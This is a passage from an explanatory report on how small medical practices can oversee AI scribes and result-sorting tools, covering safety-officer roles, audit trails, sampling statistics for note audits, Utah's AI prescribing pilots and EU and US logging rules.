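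| Drafting the safety case | Safety or digital team | Manager and Dr B | Yes, if someone else reviews it |
| Acting as safety officer | Trained clinician with time for the role | Dr A, after training, or an outsider | Yes, if she did not draft the safety case |
| Reviewing data protection | Data protection officer | The board's officer | No |
| Auditing a sample of notes | Quality team | The other doctor | Not for her own notes |
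| Investigating a serious error | Patient safety team | The other doctor or an outsider | No |
| Deciding whether to keep the tool | Executive or committee | Both doctors | Yes, using figures that someone else collected |

It helps when the person who chooses an AI tool also uses it. The AMA's *Right processes, people are critical to health AI implementation* describes a clinician who saw an AI assessment of a child and knew from experience that it was wrong. Nobody had tested the tool on children, and the organisation had forgotten to restrict it to adults. A large organisation has to bring users into its committees to catch this kind of mistake, whereas in a small practice the buyer is also a user.

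The safety documents need more care because NHS England's list of tasks separates drafting the safety case, the safety officer's review and the practice's final approval. If one doctor does all three, she approves her own work twice. Two doctors and a manager can avoid this by dividing the tasks as in the table, with Dr B giving the final approval. The review will not be fully independent, because both doctors want the scribe to work, but at least one person who did not write the safety case will read it.

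Investigating errors is the hardest role to fill. If Dr A alone had made a mistake, Dr B could investigate it. In the potassium case, Dr A signed the incomplete note and Dr B relied on it, so each has an interest in who is blamed. The manager could work out what happened and when from the records, but she could not judge whether waiting two weeks was reasonable, and both doctors pay her salary. The practice would need an outside clinician for this investigation, and a solo doctor would need one for every investigation.

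### Sharing a safety officer

SSLMCs, the local medical committees for Surrey and Sussex, think it is unrealistic for every practice to have its own officer. They advise practices to ask their integrated care board to fund and train a GP to do the job for many of them. NHS staff can take the essential and intermediate training online for free, but the practitioner level costs £475 and places are limited.

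Getting enough experience is probably a bigger obstacle than the course fee. North Central London ICB thinks group bookings could cut the fee by a quarter to a half, but it warns that the course alone does not prepare someone to do the job confidently and effectively in isolation. Officers need ongoing experience with real hazards and contact with others who do the same work. A GP who assesses one scribe a year would get little of either. Even if every practice had the money and time, having one officer in each would be a poor way to organise the work.

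North East London has tried sharing some of the safety work across practices. Its integrated care board (ICB) ran a six-month pilot of the Heidi scribe in 42 practices, with two users in each. According to Londonwide LMCs, one hazard log covered all the practices, and each then completed its own DCB0160 documents with the same outside provider and had a follow-up review after three to six months. North East London ICB's *AI Scribes for Primary Care* gives the cost to a practice as £100, and the provider tells practices about new risks that others have found. The board also supplies a data protection assessment that practices can adapt, but it does not plan to pay for the scribes.

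Training an officer in each of the 42 practices at full price would have cost £19,950, while 42 payments of £100 come to £4,200. This comparison somewhat overstates the saving from the shared approach, because a trained officer can assess several tools and the board may bear costs that the £100 does not cover.

The larger benefit of a shared log is that it covers more notes. If each of the 84 users signed 100 notes a week, the group would produce 8,400. At one dangerous error per 1,000 notes, those would contain about eight dangerous errors a week, compared with ten a year in the example practice. If an update doubled the rate, the log could show it within weeks. Doctors would have to notice and report the errors, and they may well miss many. Even with a low reporting rate, the log would contain far more information than any single practice could gather.

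Wessex LMCs (2023) explain that organisations can agree to act together on clinical risk, but each stays accountable for safety. A practice that hasn't formally joined such an agreement can't count someone else's pilot as its own assessment.

The help a practice gets also depends on where it is. According to Londonwide LMCs, North Central London's safety officers help practices complete their documents, and North West London provides example documents for three approved scribes. It lists only a data protection contact for South East and South West London. SSLMCs say many boards cannot yet give consistent support, and practices remain responsible where support is missing.

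A shared officer would need protected hours. Suppose one GP served 40 practices with three AI tools each, and spent half a day a year on each tool in each practice. That would take 60 days a year, or more than one day a week. If commissioners provided such experts, as the RCGP has called for, every group of that size would therefore need a substantial part of a doctor's working week.

### Other sources of outside help

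A primary care network could appoint an officer for its own practices, which Londonwide LMCs accept. The officer would know the practices better than a regional team would, and neighbouring doctors could easily ask her questions. But she would see fewer errors, and she might be assessing a scribe she uses in her own surgery. That conflict would be smaller than in a solo practice, because she would also draw on other practices' experience.

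Integrated care boards have more staff and are further from the consulting room, but they are not neutral. A board may want practices to adopt software because it hopes to shorten queues or save money, and may have chosen the product itself. If the officer's job depends on a successful rollout, she also has a reason to judge the product safe. A board could reduce this conflict by letting the officer stop a rollout without asking the managers responsible for it.

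Practices can also hire an outside specialist. Safehand's *The Clinical Safety Officer* argues that specialists bring experience and independence that a newly trained member of staff can't match. Safehand sells this service, but the argument is reasonable. Still, the specialist isn't fully independent, because the practice pays her and can choose someone else next year.

Suppliers have also begun to help with training. Accurx's *Empowering the next generation of safety champions* describes how the company, which sells a scribe, worked with the training provider Assuric to train more than 80 staff as clinical safety officers. A course on DCB0160 can be useful whoever arranges it, but if the supplier also drafted the hazard log and summarised the errors, the practice would lose the independent monitoring that NHS England asks for.

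Professional bodies are better placed to write safety documents than to monitor individual practices. The AMA or the RCGP could publish a safety case for a typical two-doctor practice using an AI scribe, with the local decisions left blank, so that thousands of practices would not have to write one from scratch. This would not show whether Dr A's own notes were accurate, and a national association is too far removed from the practice to investigate one patient's potassium result.

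Two small practices could do that for each other. Dr A might ask a GP from a nearby practice to look into the potassium case and occasionally read a few low-ranked test results, and do the same in return. A neighbouring GP understands the work and has no share in the practice's savings. The practices would need to remove patients' identities where possible or have a lawful basis for sharing the records. NHS England recommends a data sharing agreement when organisations share data. The reviews could become too lenient, since each doctor knows the other will soon review her work. In private practice, the neighbour may also be a competitor. Still, this is the cheapest way for a solo doctor to get a second clinician's opinion of her tools, and it doesn't have to wait for a board to fund a post.

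### What small practices do better

A small practice has some advantages in overseeing AI. If Dr A discovers that the scribe omits what patients say about their diet, she can tell Dr B and the nurse, and all three can check for the omission that afternoon. In a hospital, the same finding might pass through an incident form and a committee before it reached everyone who uses the scribe. The owners of a small practice can also stop using a tool the same day, without persuading an executive who has committed a budget to it.

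Family doctors often know their patients, which helps with both the sorting program and draft notes. A doctor might open a mildly abnormal result early because she knows the patient is frail.

These strengths help most with errors in one patient's care. They help much less with a slow decline in a tool's accuracy or a fault that affects one patient in 5,000, because no doctor in a small practice sees enough cases to notice either. Detecting these problems requires data from outside the practice.

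Working closely together can also discourage criticism. Dr B may find it awkward to tell the only other partner that her notes are careless, and the nurse may find it even harder because both doctors employ her. A large organisation can let staff report errors anonymously, but in a team of four everyone would guess who had written the report.

The team's knowledge may also be lost when someone is away. If staff rely on memory to know that the scribe handles diet badly, a locum covering for Dr A on Monday will not know to check for it. Londonwide LMCs advise practices to make their training on the scribe available to locums, which requires a written record.

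## What record would show that a physician used judgement?

A practice can easily prove that a locum attended its training on the AI scribe, because she signs a sheet. It is harder to prove that she later used her judgement on a particular note. Practices already keep two relevant records, the patient's chart and the access log, but neither was designed to show this.

The chart records what the doctor decided and, if she is careful, why. For the visit when the patient mentioned the salt substitute, it contains the note Dr A signed but not the AI scribe's draft, so a reader can't tell which sentences she wrote, corrected or left alone. NHS England calls it good practice to add a line stating that a scribe helped produce the text. This line shows that AI was involved. Its standard wording also includes a statement that a professional has reviewed the text, but the same wording would appear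 however brief Dr A's review was.

The access log lists who opened or changed a patient's record, and when. It might show that Dr A opened the record at 11:20 and signed the note at 11:52. Researchers use these logs to study how clinicians work, but Noori, Boussina and colleagues (2025) point out in *A global log for medical AI* that the logs do not capture the use of AI models.

A full audit trail would add the scribe's version, the draft itself and a record that Dr A signed it after, say, 40 seconds without changing a word. Noori and colleagues have designed MedLog, a standard format for such trails. Each time a person or a program uses an AI model, MedLog creates an entry with nine fields: the model and its version, the user, the patient, the input, any intermediate steps, the output, the outcome, the user's feedback, and technical details such as the time. The researchers tested it in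 four settings, including an intensive care unit in Bern and appointment scheduling in New York, but not in a small practice.

### One entry, filled in

Suppose the sorting program in the example practice marks a 71-year-old man's blood count as routine. His haemoglobin is only slightly below normal, but Dr B sees that it was much higher last year and knows that he takes ibuprofen, which can cause slow bleeding in the stomach. A useful entry would look like this.

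| Field | Entry | Who or what supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Tool and version | Results sorter 4.2 | Software |
| Input | Haemoglobin 124 g/L, male, 71; no earlier results | Software |
| Output | "Routine", 31st of 40 | Software |
| Time shown | 13:06:10 | Software |
| Time acted on | 13:08:25 | Software |
| Edits | Priority changed from routine to same day | Software |
| Acceptance or override | Override | Software |
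| Reason | "Was 151 last year. Takes ibuprofen most days." | Dr B |
| Final decision | Phoned patient, stopped ibuprofen, repeat count and iron tests tomorrow | Dr B, in the chart |
| Reviewer | Dr B | Software, from her login |

Dr B would write the decision in the chart anyway, so she has to add only the reason, which takes perhaps 15 seconds to type. The reason is the best evidence of her judgement because it gives two facts the program did not have.

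The input field shows that the program went wrong because it received only that day's result. It will probably make the same mistake with other patients whose haemoglobin has fallen a long way but is still close to normal. An audit trail that stored only the output would show the wrong ranking but not its cause.

The Bern pilot found a similar fault this way. Its AI system estimated each patient's risk of circulatory failure. Among patients who deteriorated within eight hours, the average estimate fell from 0.18 to 0.01 as the time since their last blood test rose from under 2 hours to over 22. A doctor might be reassured by a low estimate that could just mean nobody had tested the patient recently. Tests before the system went into use had suggested that this effect was minor.

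### What the trail can and cannot prove

Dr B's entry is good evidence of judgement because she disagreed and gave a reason that anyone can check. Agreement is much harder to interpret. If she accepted the other 39 rankings that day, an entry reading "routine, accepted, 12 seconds" would look the same whether or not she had thought about the result. A click on "approve" after four seconds shows that someone was present but not that they used judgement, because at 240 words a minute they could have read only 16 words of a draft note.

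A longer time would not show whether she used judgement either, because an entry about a correct output can't show what she would have done with a wrong one. The evidence has to come from cases where the output was wrong, and someone must first identify those cases, often from what happened to the patient afterwards.

MedLog has an outcome field for this reason. In its pilot in Ho Chi Minh City, an AI system warned of worsening tetanus, and a study doctor who was not treating the patients assessed the alerts. When Noori and colleagues later examined one patient's log, they found five alerts that the doctor had dismissed or marked as uncertain within the six hours before the disease reached its most severe grade. The system had also raised about 20 false alarms for that patient, so the doctor was right to doubt many of the alerts. Reviewers needed the recorded outcomes to tell the good dismissals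 from the bad ones.

A physician's agreement with the software can be more convincing evidence of judgement if she recorded her own view first. If Dr B enters her impression before the tool displays its suggestion, the timestamps show that she did not copy the answer, but not that she would have changed her mind for a good reason or kept to her view when the software was wrong.

In the potassium case, a full trail would make Dr B look careful, because she read the note and consulted the reference tool before acting. It would show that Dr A signed the draft without changes, which could also happen if the draft were perfect. Only the recording or the transcript would show that the patient had mentioned the salt substitute.

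### Viewing time, edit rates and override rates

Researchers have tried to infer from computer logs whether clinicians consider what software shows them. Viewing time is the easiest sign to collect. *Habit and Automaticity in Medical Alert Override*, a 2022 study, treats dismissing an alert in under a second as probably automatic, because the physician is unlikely to have assessed its content. A very short viewing time can therefore be evidence that the physician didn't review the alert, but a longer one is only weak evidence that they did.

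*Use of Electronic Health Record Access and Audit Logs* (2019) tracked 616 alerts that primary care physicians opened. When they did not go straight on to the patient's record, the alert stayed on the screen for a median of 15 seconds and an average of 26. Some physicians may have spent that time reading, and others talking to a colleague. Logs can also record too little time. Epic's stop counting after five seconds without activity, so a doctor who sits still to think can appear to have rushed.

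In the same study, the physician opened the patient's record immediately after 34% of the alerts. She did so after 28% of the alerts that only gave information and 55% of those that recommended something about medication, though there were only 31 medication alerts. Reviewing an alert includes comparing it with the record, so opening the record is better evidence of review than time alone. But a physician who already knows the patient may not need to open the record, and one who does may not read the relevant part.

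In Bern, doctors seemed to check the software by ordering tests. They measured lactate, a sign of poor circulation, within four hours of 74% of alarms, compared with 60% of similar periods without an alarm. Noori and colleagues caution that the doctors may have noticed the deterioration themselves and would have ordered the test without an alarm.

An edit shows that a physician looked at the draft, but in the experiment with portal messages, physicians edited some of the faulty drafts and still left the planted error in. The edit rate also depends on the software. If the scribe improves, a doctor will make fewer edits even if she reads just as closely, while a doctor who dislikes its style may rewrite every note without checking the facts. Counting only edits that change a clinical fact would be more useful, but someone would have to identify those edits.

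Override rates seem closer to a measure of judgement, but they can be miscounted. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses*, a 2022 study of medication alerts, found that many physicians who appeared to accept an alert ordered the same prescription again later. The researchers counted an identical prescription within 48 hours as an override. A log that stopped at the first response would have recorded these physicians as following the advice.

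Circumstances also affect how often prescribers override alerts. *Mixed methods study of medication-related decision support alerts experienced during electronic prescribing* observed 119 alerts in an English hospital and found that prescribers overrode most of them. They overrode alerts about blood clot risk less often outside ward rounds, which suggests that the timing of an alert matters as well as its content. The researchers did not assess whether the overrides were clinically appropriate, and prescribers may have behaved differently because someone was watching.

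A clinician may even ignore an alert because she already knows about the problem. In the Vietnamese pilot, clinicians were more likely to ignore alerts about the sickest patients, possibly because the deterioration was already obvious. Alert fatigue would produce the same pattern. A small practice would have even more trouble distinguishing the two explanations, because it has few cases and usually no researcher to follow them up. It could treat a very fast approval or a sudden change in a doctor's habits as a reason to review some cases, but not as a measure of her judgement.

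### Why the practice may not have the trail

Most of the fields in Dr B's entry come from the software, so the supplier often holds them. NHS England's scribe guidance suggests asking suppliers how long they keep audio, transcripts, user interactions and final outputs. User interactions matter most for showing review, because they could include the edits and the times. A practice should also ask whether it can download these data in a readable form, including after the contract ends.

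English practices have a stronger legal position here than their size suggests. NHS England says the healthcare organisation should be the data controller, which decides why and how a scribe uses patients' information, and should give the supplier clear instructions on storage and retention. But an instruction does little if the product has no setting for it, and a two-doctor practice can't make the supplier build one.

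Privacy rules also encourage deletion. Under NHS England's guidance, a practice could delete the recording and the transcript once a professional has signed the summary, unless it needs them longer to monitor the tool's safety and accuracy. Deleting them protects patients from a leak of their conversations but destroys the only evidence of what the scribe left out.

Keeping the draft would be a compromise. It takes up little space, and comparing it with the signed note shows every edit. The comparison can't reveal an omission that both versions share, as in the salt substitute case, so a practice that wants to find such omissions has to keep some transcripts for a while. The practice would then have to change what it tells patients, because NHS England's suggested wording says the recording will be deleted once the professional has checked the notes. Patients can also ask for copies of any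 recordings the practice still holds. When they do, the practice must pause deletion and usually has a month to respond.

A chatbot in a web browser usually leaves nothing in the patient's record. If Dr B asked her potassium question through a personal account, the exchange might remain in her chat history, where neither Dr A nor an investigator would think to look. She could paste the question and answer into the chart, but she would probably forget most often on the busy days when a record would be most useful.

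Finally, a supplier can update the model behind a product without notice and without changing the product's name, and the version number in the trail is only as informative as the supplier makes it. The practice also cannot reliably recreate an old answer by asking again. In MedLog's San Diego pilot, a language model answered the same questions about the same patients several times, and its answers varied for about 16% of the patient-question pairs. The trail therefore has to store the exact output the doctor saw.

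### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act will require some of this logging. Under Article 12, makers of high-risk systems must build in automatic logs that help to identify risks and monitor how the system works. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers, including solo doctors, must keep the logs under their control for a period suited to the system's purpose and for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* describes the same duty for makers, covering the logs under their control. If the maker runs the software on its own servers, the practice may have no logs to keep, and neither retention rule gives it a right to a copy.

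These logs do not have to show that a doctor reviewed anything. The Act's requirement to log who verified a result applies only to remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*. A maker of retinal software could meet the minimum with a log of images, results and malfunctions. The six-month minimum for keeping logs is also short compared with the years a negligence claim can take to emerge, though a maker or a practice may keep them for longer.

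The proposed delay to these duties took effect on 27 July 2026, when an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The high-risk duties will apply to AI in medical devices from 2 August 2028 (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). They will not cover most scribes or general chatbots.

IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* warns small organisations that an organisational chart does not prove oversight. It calls for a named reviewer with the authority to decide, a trigger for stepping in, a route for escalating problems and a record of what happens when the system behaves abnormally. The example practice could write down everything except the record on a single page, and the audit trail would then show whether the doctors followed it.

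The United States has a more specific rule, but it does not cover most AI. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) sets the criteria for certifying electronic record systems, and doctors who treat Medicare patients have a financial reason to use a certified one. *9 Key Functionalities and Requirements of the New (b)(11) DSI Criterion* (2024) explains that a certified system must let users give feedback on some decision support. The feedback data must include at least the intervention, the action taken, any user feedback, the user's identity, the date and the location. These make up nearly half of the fields in Dr B's entry.

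The requirement covers only "evidence-based" interventions, such as a fixed rule that warns about a drug allergy, and not "predictive" ones, which use models that learn from data. A record system must therefore be able to capture a doctor's response to the older, simpler software, but it does not have to be able to capture a response to an AI risk score.

ONC's latest rule, HTI-5, takes effect on 28 December 2026 and keeps this arrangement. *HTI-5 Proposed Rule Chart* shows that ONC had proposed dropping the privacy and security certification criteria, including those for tamper-resistant access logs and audit reports. The final rule keeps them, according to National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification*. But developers of certified systems no longer have to support standard disclosures about their predictive tools or follow ONC's risk management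 requirements for those tools.

Hospitals and clinicians objected that this leaves them to vet the AI, as Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026) reports. Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) predicts that many of the removed capabilities will depend on contracts and advises providers to review theirs. ONC may return to AI oversight in its next set of rules.

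### What the trail costs

The physician in the example practice handles 75 notes, results and messages a day. Typing a reason for each, at 15 seconds apiece, would take her about 19 minutes on top of the review itself. Typing one only when she overrode the software, perhaps four times a day, would take one minute. New Zealand's duty to record reasons is similarly limited, mainly to departures with significant implications for the patient. Choosing from a menu of standard reasons would be faster still, but a doctor in a hurry may pick the first one.

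Storage is less of a problem for a small practice than for an intensive care unit. The Bern pilot produced 223,840 entries for 212 patients because the software recalculated their risk every five minutes. The example practice would produce about 37,500 a year. Noori and colleagues suggest keeping compact entries for everything and detailed ones for a sample or for risky cases. Their smallest version, for places with few resources, contains only the technical details, the model and the output. That could help trace a faulty model, but it omits what the doctor did. A practice that wanted evidence of judgement would have to add her action and her reason.

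Someone also has to set up the system. MedLog can intercept requests to a model without the vendor's cooperation, but this takes technical skill that a two-doctor practice doesn't have. Such a practice can realistically keep only what the vendor's product can export and a few lines typed in the chart.

A log can help or harm a doctor in court. If the man with low haemoglobin later complained about his care, Dr B could use it to show that she had spotted the problem and telephoned him the same day. But the log would also contain the entries from the afternoon when she accepted 40 rankings in 90 seconds, and a patient's lawyer could ask for them and compare them with her usual pace. Keeping the log separate from the medical record, as MedLog allows, reduces the number of copies of patient data but probably would not stop a court from ordering the practice to disclose the log.

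Some doctors may decide they are safer keeping no record of how they reviewed the AI's advice. Having no record would protect a careless doctor more than a careful one, who would have only her memory and a signature to show that she had checked the advice. Deleting entries after a complaint would look far worse than never having kept them.

The World Medical Association is concerned about surveillance of clinicians through the data that AI systems now collect, including keystrokes, voice recordings, workflow metrics and prescribing patterns. It wants practices to collect only what they need and never use the data to set unrealistic quotas. Administrative oversight and commercial analytics should each require a separate ethical review and the clinician's consent. Two partners who check each other's entries can agree on this fairly easily, but their nurse is in a weaker position because her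 employers are the ones asking for her consent. The supplier may also hold data on all three, so the contract should specify how it can use that data.

The association's rule against penalising clinicians does not bind courts or licensing bodies, so the partners cannot promise the nurse that nobody will ever use the audit trail against her. They can promise not to rank staff by speed or number of overrides. This would also make the data more reliable, because a doctor who knows she is being timed can leave a note open without reading it.

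## How can a small practice turn the principle into a routine?

A practice can learn more about how well its doctors check notes by comparing a few signed notes with transcripts of the visits than by logging how long the doctors took. Two doctors and a manager can do this without buying anything, as long as the AI scribe keeps transcripts for a few days. Most other methods open to a small practice are just as ordinary, but the evidence for them is uneven, and no published trial seems to have tested a whole routine in a practice of this size.

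### Listing the tools and sorting their uses

A practice can start by listing the AI tools its staff use. The manager can ask each person, then check the practice's existing software, because suppliers often add AI features in updates. Physicians Practice's *Physician AI use is surging. Is your practice ready?* (2026) advises practices to also include personal subscriptions to products such as ChatGPT. These would not appear on the practice's invoices.

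The doctors then approve or reject each tool. *Ambient Voice Technology (AVT) in General Practice*, a toolkit from One Care, a federation of general practices in the Bristol area, includes a template policy that limits staff to tools formally approved by a partner or another authorised person. Making the first list might take the manager two hours. No study shows that such lists prevent harm. A flat ban may lead staff to hide what they use, so it helps to ask what they used a rejected tool for and offer an approved one that does the same job.

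Next, the doctors should sort uses rather than products by possible harm, because one chatbot can do both trivial and dangerous work. For each use, they can ask how badly a mistake could hurt a patient and whether anyone would notice in time. A chatbot that shortens a guideline for a doctor's own reading needs only an occasional check. If it also answers questions about doses, the doctor should check every dose against a formulary. All the scribe's notes need a full check, because nobody can tell from the draft alone whether it leaves out something important.

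Some dangerous outputs still look minor, as the raised potassium did. Automatic referral to a clinician is a partial answer. Under a temporary exemption from Utah's licensing rules, a company called Legion is testing AI that renews psychiatric prescriptions. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, the software has "hard stops" that send a case to a human clinician whenever there are signs of suicidality, mania, pregnancy or severe side effects, or when the patient asks for a person.

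The example practice could write a similar list for its test results. A doctor would read every abnormal potassium, kidney function or haemoglobin result by midday, wherever the program ranked it. The two doctors would need perhaps an hour to agree on the list. With it, Dr B would have seen the potassium result at lunchtime instead of in the evening.

### Forming a view before seeing the AI's answer

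A doctor who sees the software's answer before deciding may anchor on it, so it seems sensible for her to decide first. Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested both orders in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, with 70 American physicians, nearly all in internal medicine. One group saw diagnoses from a customised GPT-4 before working through written cases. The other group gave their own answers first, then showed them to the software and could revise them.

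Physicians scored 85% when they saw the AI's answer first and 82% when they decided first, a difference that could be due to chance. They scored 75% with conventional resources alone. On the final diagnosis and next steps, those who saw the AI's answer first scored 8.9 points higher than those who decided first. Deciding first took an average of 57 seconds longer per case, though this difference could also be due to chance.

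The trial therefore does not support the idea that deciding first makes doctors more accurate. One possible reason is that the software was given the physician's answer, and a second opinion that repeats the first is of little use. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's supposedly independent analysis included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when it had been given them, and 3% of the time when it had not.

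Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, measured the same problem in 21 configurations of eight language models, using 61 published cases. When the prompt included a clinician's reasoning that lacked the correct diagnosis, the models were on average 5.4 percentage points less likely to list that diagnosis. The drop was 29.8 points for GPT-4o, while some newer models barely changed. Telling the model that the clinician was uncertain recovered much of the lost accuracy in the three models on which the researchers tested this.

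A doctor can avoid the problem by writing her view in the chart and leaving it out of her question. She still has to give the software all the facts. Neither study tested this combination in practice, but it keeps the two opinions separate and adds perhaps 15 seconds per question.

Wrong AI advice can still mislead a doctor who decides first. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a radiography study, participants interpreted each image before they saw the AI's feedback. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 points when the feedback was correct and fell by 4.8 points overall when it was wrong. Among students, wrong feedback was followed by a 9.6-point drop.

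Writing down the clinician's first view gives the practice something to learn from. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis*, a review, recommends recording the clinician's initial decision, the AI's result and the final decision, then looking for cases where a correct initial decision became an incorrect final one. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after the physician consulted the AI and fell in 12. A practice could review its own changed decisions in the same way, though it would often have to wait weeks to learn which answer was right.

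Software could also hide the advice most likely to be wrong. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias* (2025) tested this with hospital clinicians and found less harm from automation bias overall, but more missed diagnoses. A practice can only ask for this feature, because the supplier has to build it.

With a scribe, the nearest equivalent is for the doctor to jot down, before opening the draft, what the note must contain. At ten seconds a visit, that takes just over three minutes a day. Nobody seems to have tested this in an experiment, but it targets omissions, the most common scribe errors. It would have worked for Dr A only if she had recognised that the salt substitute mattered or had routinely listed everything a patient starts or stops taking.

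Clinicians can easily drop the habit of deciding before they consult the AI. Six of the 43 physicians whom Everett and colleagues asked to decide first did not follow the instructions in every case, for instance by pasting in the case without their own answer. A practice would do better to require this step only for new diagnoses and changes of treatment than to require it everywhere and have clinicians soon abandon it.

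### What a sample of notes can show

A practice may check only a sample of the AI's output for low-risk uses. The doctor who saw the patient still reads every note, and auditing a sample of notes shows how well doctors catch errors. The manager should choose these notes at random after the doctors have signed them, because doctors will read notes more carefully if they know which ones will be audited.

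If a fraction *p* of signed notes contains an error, the chance that *n* randomly chosen notes are all error-free is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. That chance is below 5% when *p* is above about 3/*n*, a result statisticians call the rule of three. Thirty error-free notes therefore rule out, with 95% confidence, only error rates above about 10%, and twenty rule out only rates above about 15%.

The same formula gives the chance that an audit will find errors that occur at a known rate. If 2% of notes contain an error, a sample of 20 has a 33% chance (1 − 0.98²⁰) of including at least one of them. The example practice signs about 870 notes a month, so about 17 would contain errors, yet two audits in three would find none. A month with no errors found therefore doesn't justify checking notes less carefully.

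| Notes in the sample | If all are clean, rules out rates above | Chance of finding an error if 2% of notes have one | Chance if 1 note in 1,000 has one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (one practice, one month) | 15% | 33% | 2% |
| 40 (two practices, one month) | 7.5% | 55% | 4% |
| 200 (ten practices, one month) | 1.5% | 98% | 18% |
| 240 (one practice, one year) | 1.25% | 99% | 21% |
| 840 (42 practices, one month) | 0.4% | Almost 100% | 57% |

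Ten practices that pool their audits learn almost as much in a month as one practice learns in a year, by which time the supplier may have replaced the model. A group of 42 practices, the number in the North East London pilot, would have a better than even chance each month of finding a one-in-1,000 error.

Pooling works only if the practices use the same version of the same product and agree on what counts as an error. It can also hide careless doctors, because if those at one practice in ten sign their notes unread, the pooled error rate will rise only slightly. The pooled results are therefore useful for judging the tool, while each practice's own 20 notes are a rough check on its doctors' habits.

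All these figures assume that the auditor spots every error in the sample. If she catches only a third, as the physicians did with the planted errors in drafted messages, the rule becomes 9/*n*, and 20 apparently clean notes exclude only error rates above about 45%. An auditor with a transcript should catch more, because she can compare the note with what the patient said.

Scribes leave something out of most notes, so the practice should count only errors that could change what the next clinician does, such as a missing drug. At four minutes a note, auditing 20 notes a month would take 80 minutes.

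### The numbers Utah uses

Unlike most schemes for overseeing medical AI, Utah's agreement with the company Nolla Health specifies how many outputs a person must check. Since October 2026, Nolla's app has been able to prescribe eight acne creams and gels to adults. It does not prescribe pills or treat severe acne. Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* that the pilot has three stages of physician review.

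In Utah's pilot of AI-issued prescriptions, physicians approve every prescription for the first 100 patients before it goes out. For the next 400, they review the prescriptions afterwards, and from then on they check only a sample. Published accounts differ on how often the later reviews happen. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes daily reviews in the second stage and a weekly sample in the third. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) reports weekly reviews followed by a monthly check of at least 10%.

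According to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026), the app can move to the next stage only if its prescriptions match the reviewing physicians' decisions at least 95% of the time and it misses no hard stops. These thresholds are clearer than anything the medical associations have written, but 100 patients are too few to prove much. If physicians disagreed with five of 100 prescriptions, the true rate of disagreement could still be as high as 11%. If only five of the patients had a hard stop, an app that misses one hard stop in five would still catch all five about a third of the time.

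Agreement with a physician also isn't the same as being right, particularly if she sees the app's choice before making her own.

Legion has to pass a larger test, in which a physician reviews its first 250 renewal requests beforehand and must agree with more than 98% of the decisions. For the next 1,000, which are reviewed afterwards, agreement must exceed 99%. At another company, Doctronic, a physician must review the first 250 renewals in each class of drugs, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. Counting each class separately is a good idea, because software that handles blood pressure tablets well may still handle inhalers poorly.

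Early results show why these checks should come before the software acts alone. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals Doctronic recommended in its first five months, a rate that would fall well short of Legion's standard. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* recorded no serious safety incidents but no robust evidence of benefit.

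The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) urged the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot immediately and complained that nobody had consulted the board. The state kept the pilot but removed two drugs from it. HealthDay reports that Nolla met with the board before launching and that a physician chosen by the board will oversee Nolla's reviews.

The example practice could copy Utah's stages for its sorting program. For the first 500 results, the doctors would read in order of arrival and mark the urgent ones before looking at the program's ranking. At 80 results a day, this would take just over six working days and add little reading. But if 2% of results are urgent, the trial would include only ten urgent results. Even if the program ranked all ten near the top, it might still miss up to a quarter of urgent results later. However well the trial goes, the practice should keep its list of results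 that a doctor always reads by midday.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) makes Nolla fully responsible for monitoring its software and prohibits its user terms from excluding liability for harm from the outputs. A practice that reduces its own checks usually has no such commitments from its supplier.

### When to stop using a tool

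The doctors should agree on a stopping rule before they see any audit results, because a doctor who likes a tool can easily find a reason to keep using it. They should pause the tool the same day if an error harms a patient, or would have harmed one if someone had not caught it by luck.

Suppose the practice accepts errors in 2% of its notes. If it paused the scribe after finding one error in the monthly sample of 20 notes, it would pause unnecessarily in a third of months. If it waited for two errors, it would pause unnecessarily in 6% of months and still have a 61% chance each month of catching a scribe with a 10% error rate. Over a year, the two-error rule has about an even chance of causing at least one unnecessary pause.

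That is tolerable because a pause causes little disruption. While the scribe is paused, the doctors type their notes until they understand the problem. If it saves them as much time as it saved the Dutch GPs, each loses about 14 minutes a day. When the sorting program is paused, the practice reads results in order of arrival.

A practice should also recheck the tool after a software update. TechTarget reports that Michelle Mello of Stanford has warned of "scope creep", in which vendors significantly change a tool after its adoption without the same scrutiny as before. If an update raised the error rate to 10%, an extra sample of 20 notes in the first week would have an 88% chance of including at least one error. The sample would probably miss a rise from 2% to 4%. These thresholds come from arithmetic, and nobody has shown that they are right for patients.

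### When the software fails

A plan for failure has to cover both an outage and the discovery of a fault. For an outage, the practice can set out in half a page who tells the staff, how the doctors write their notes, and in what order they read results. It could rehearse by turning off its AI tools for one morning every three months. A doctor with ten visits that morning would lose about seven minutes that the AI scribe would have saved. The rehearsal would show whether the plan works, but it is probably too infrequent to maintain a skill.

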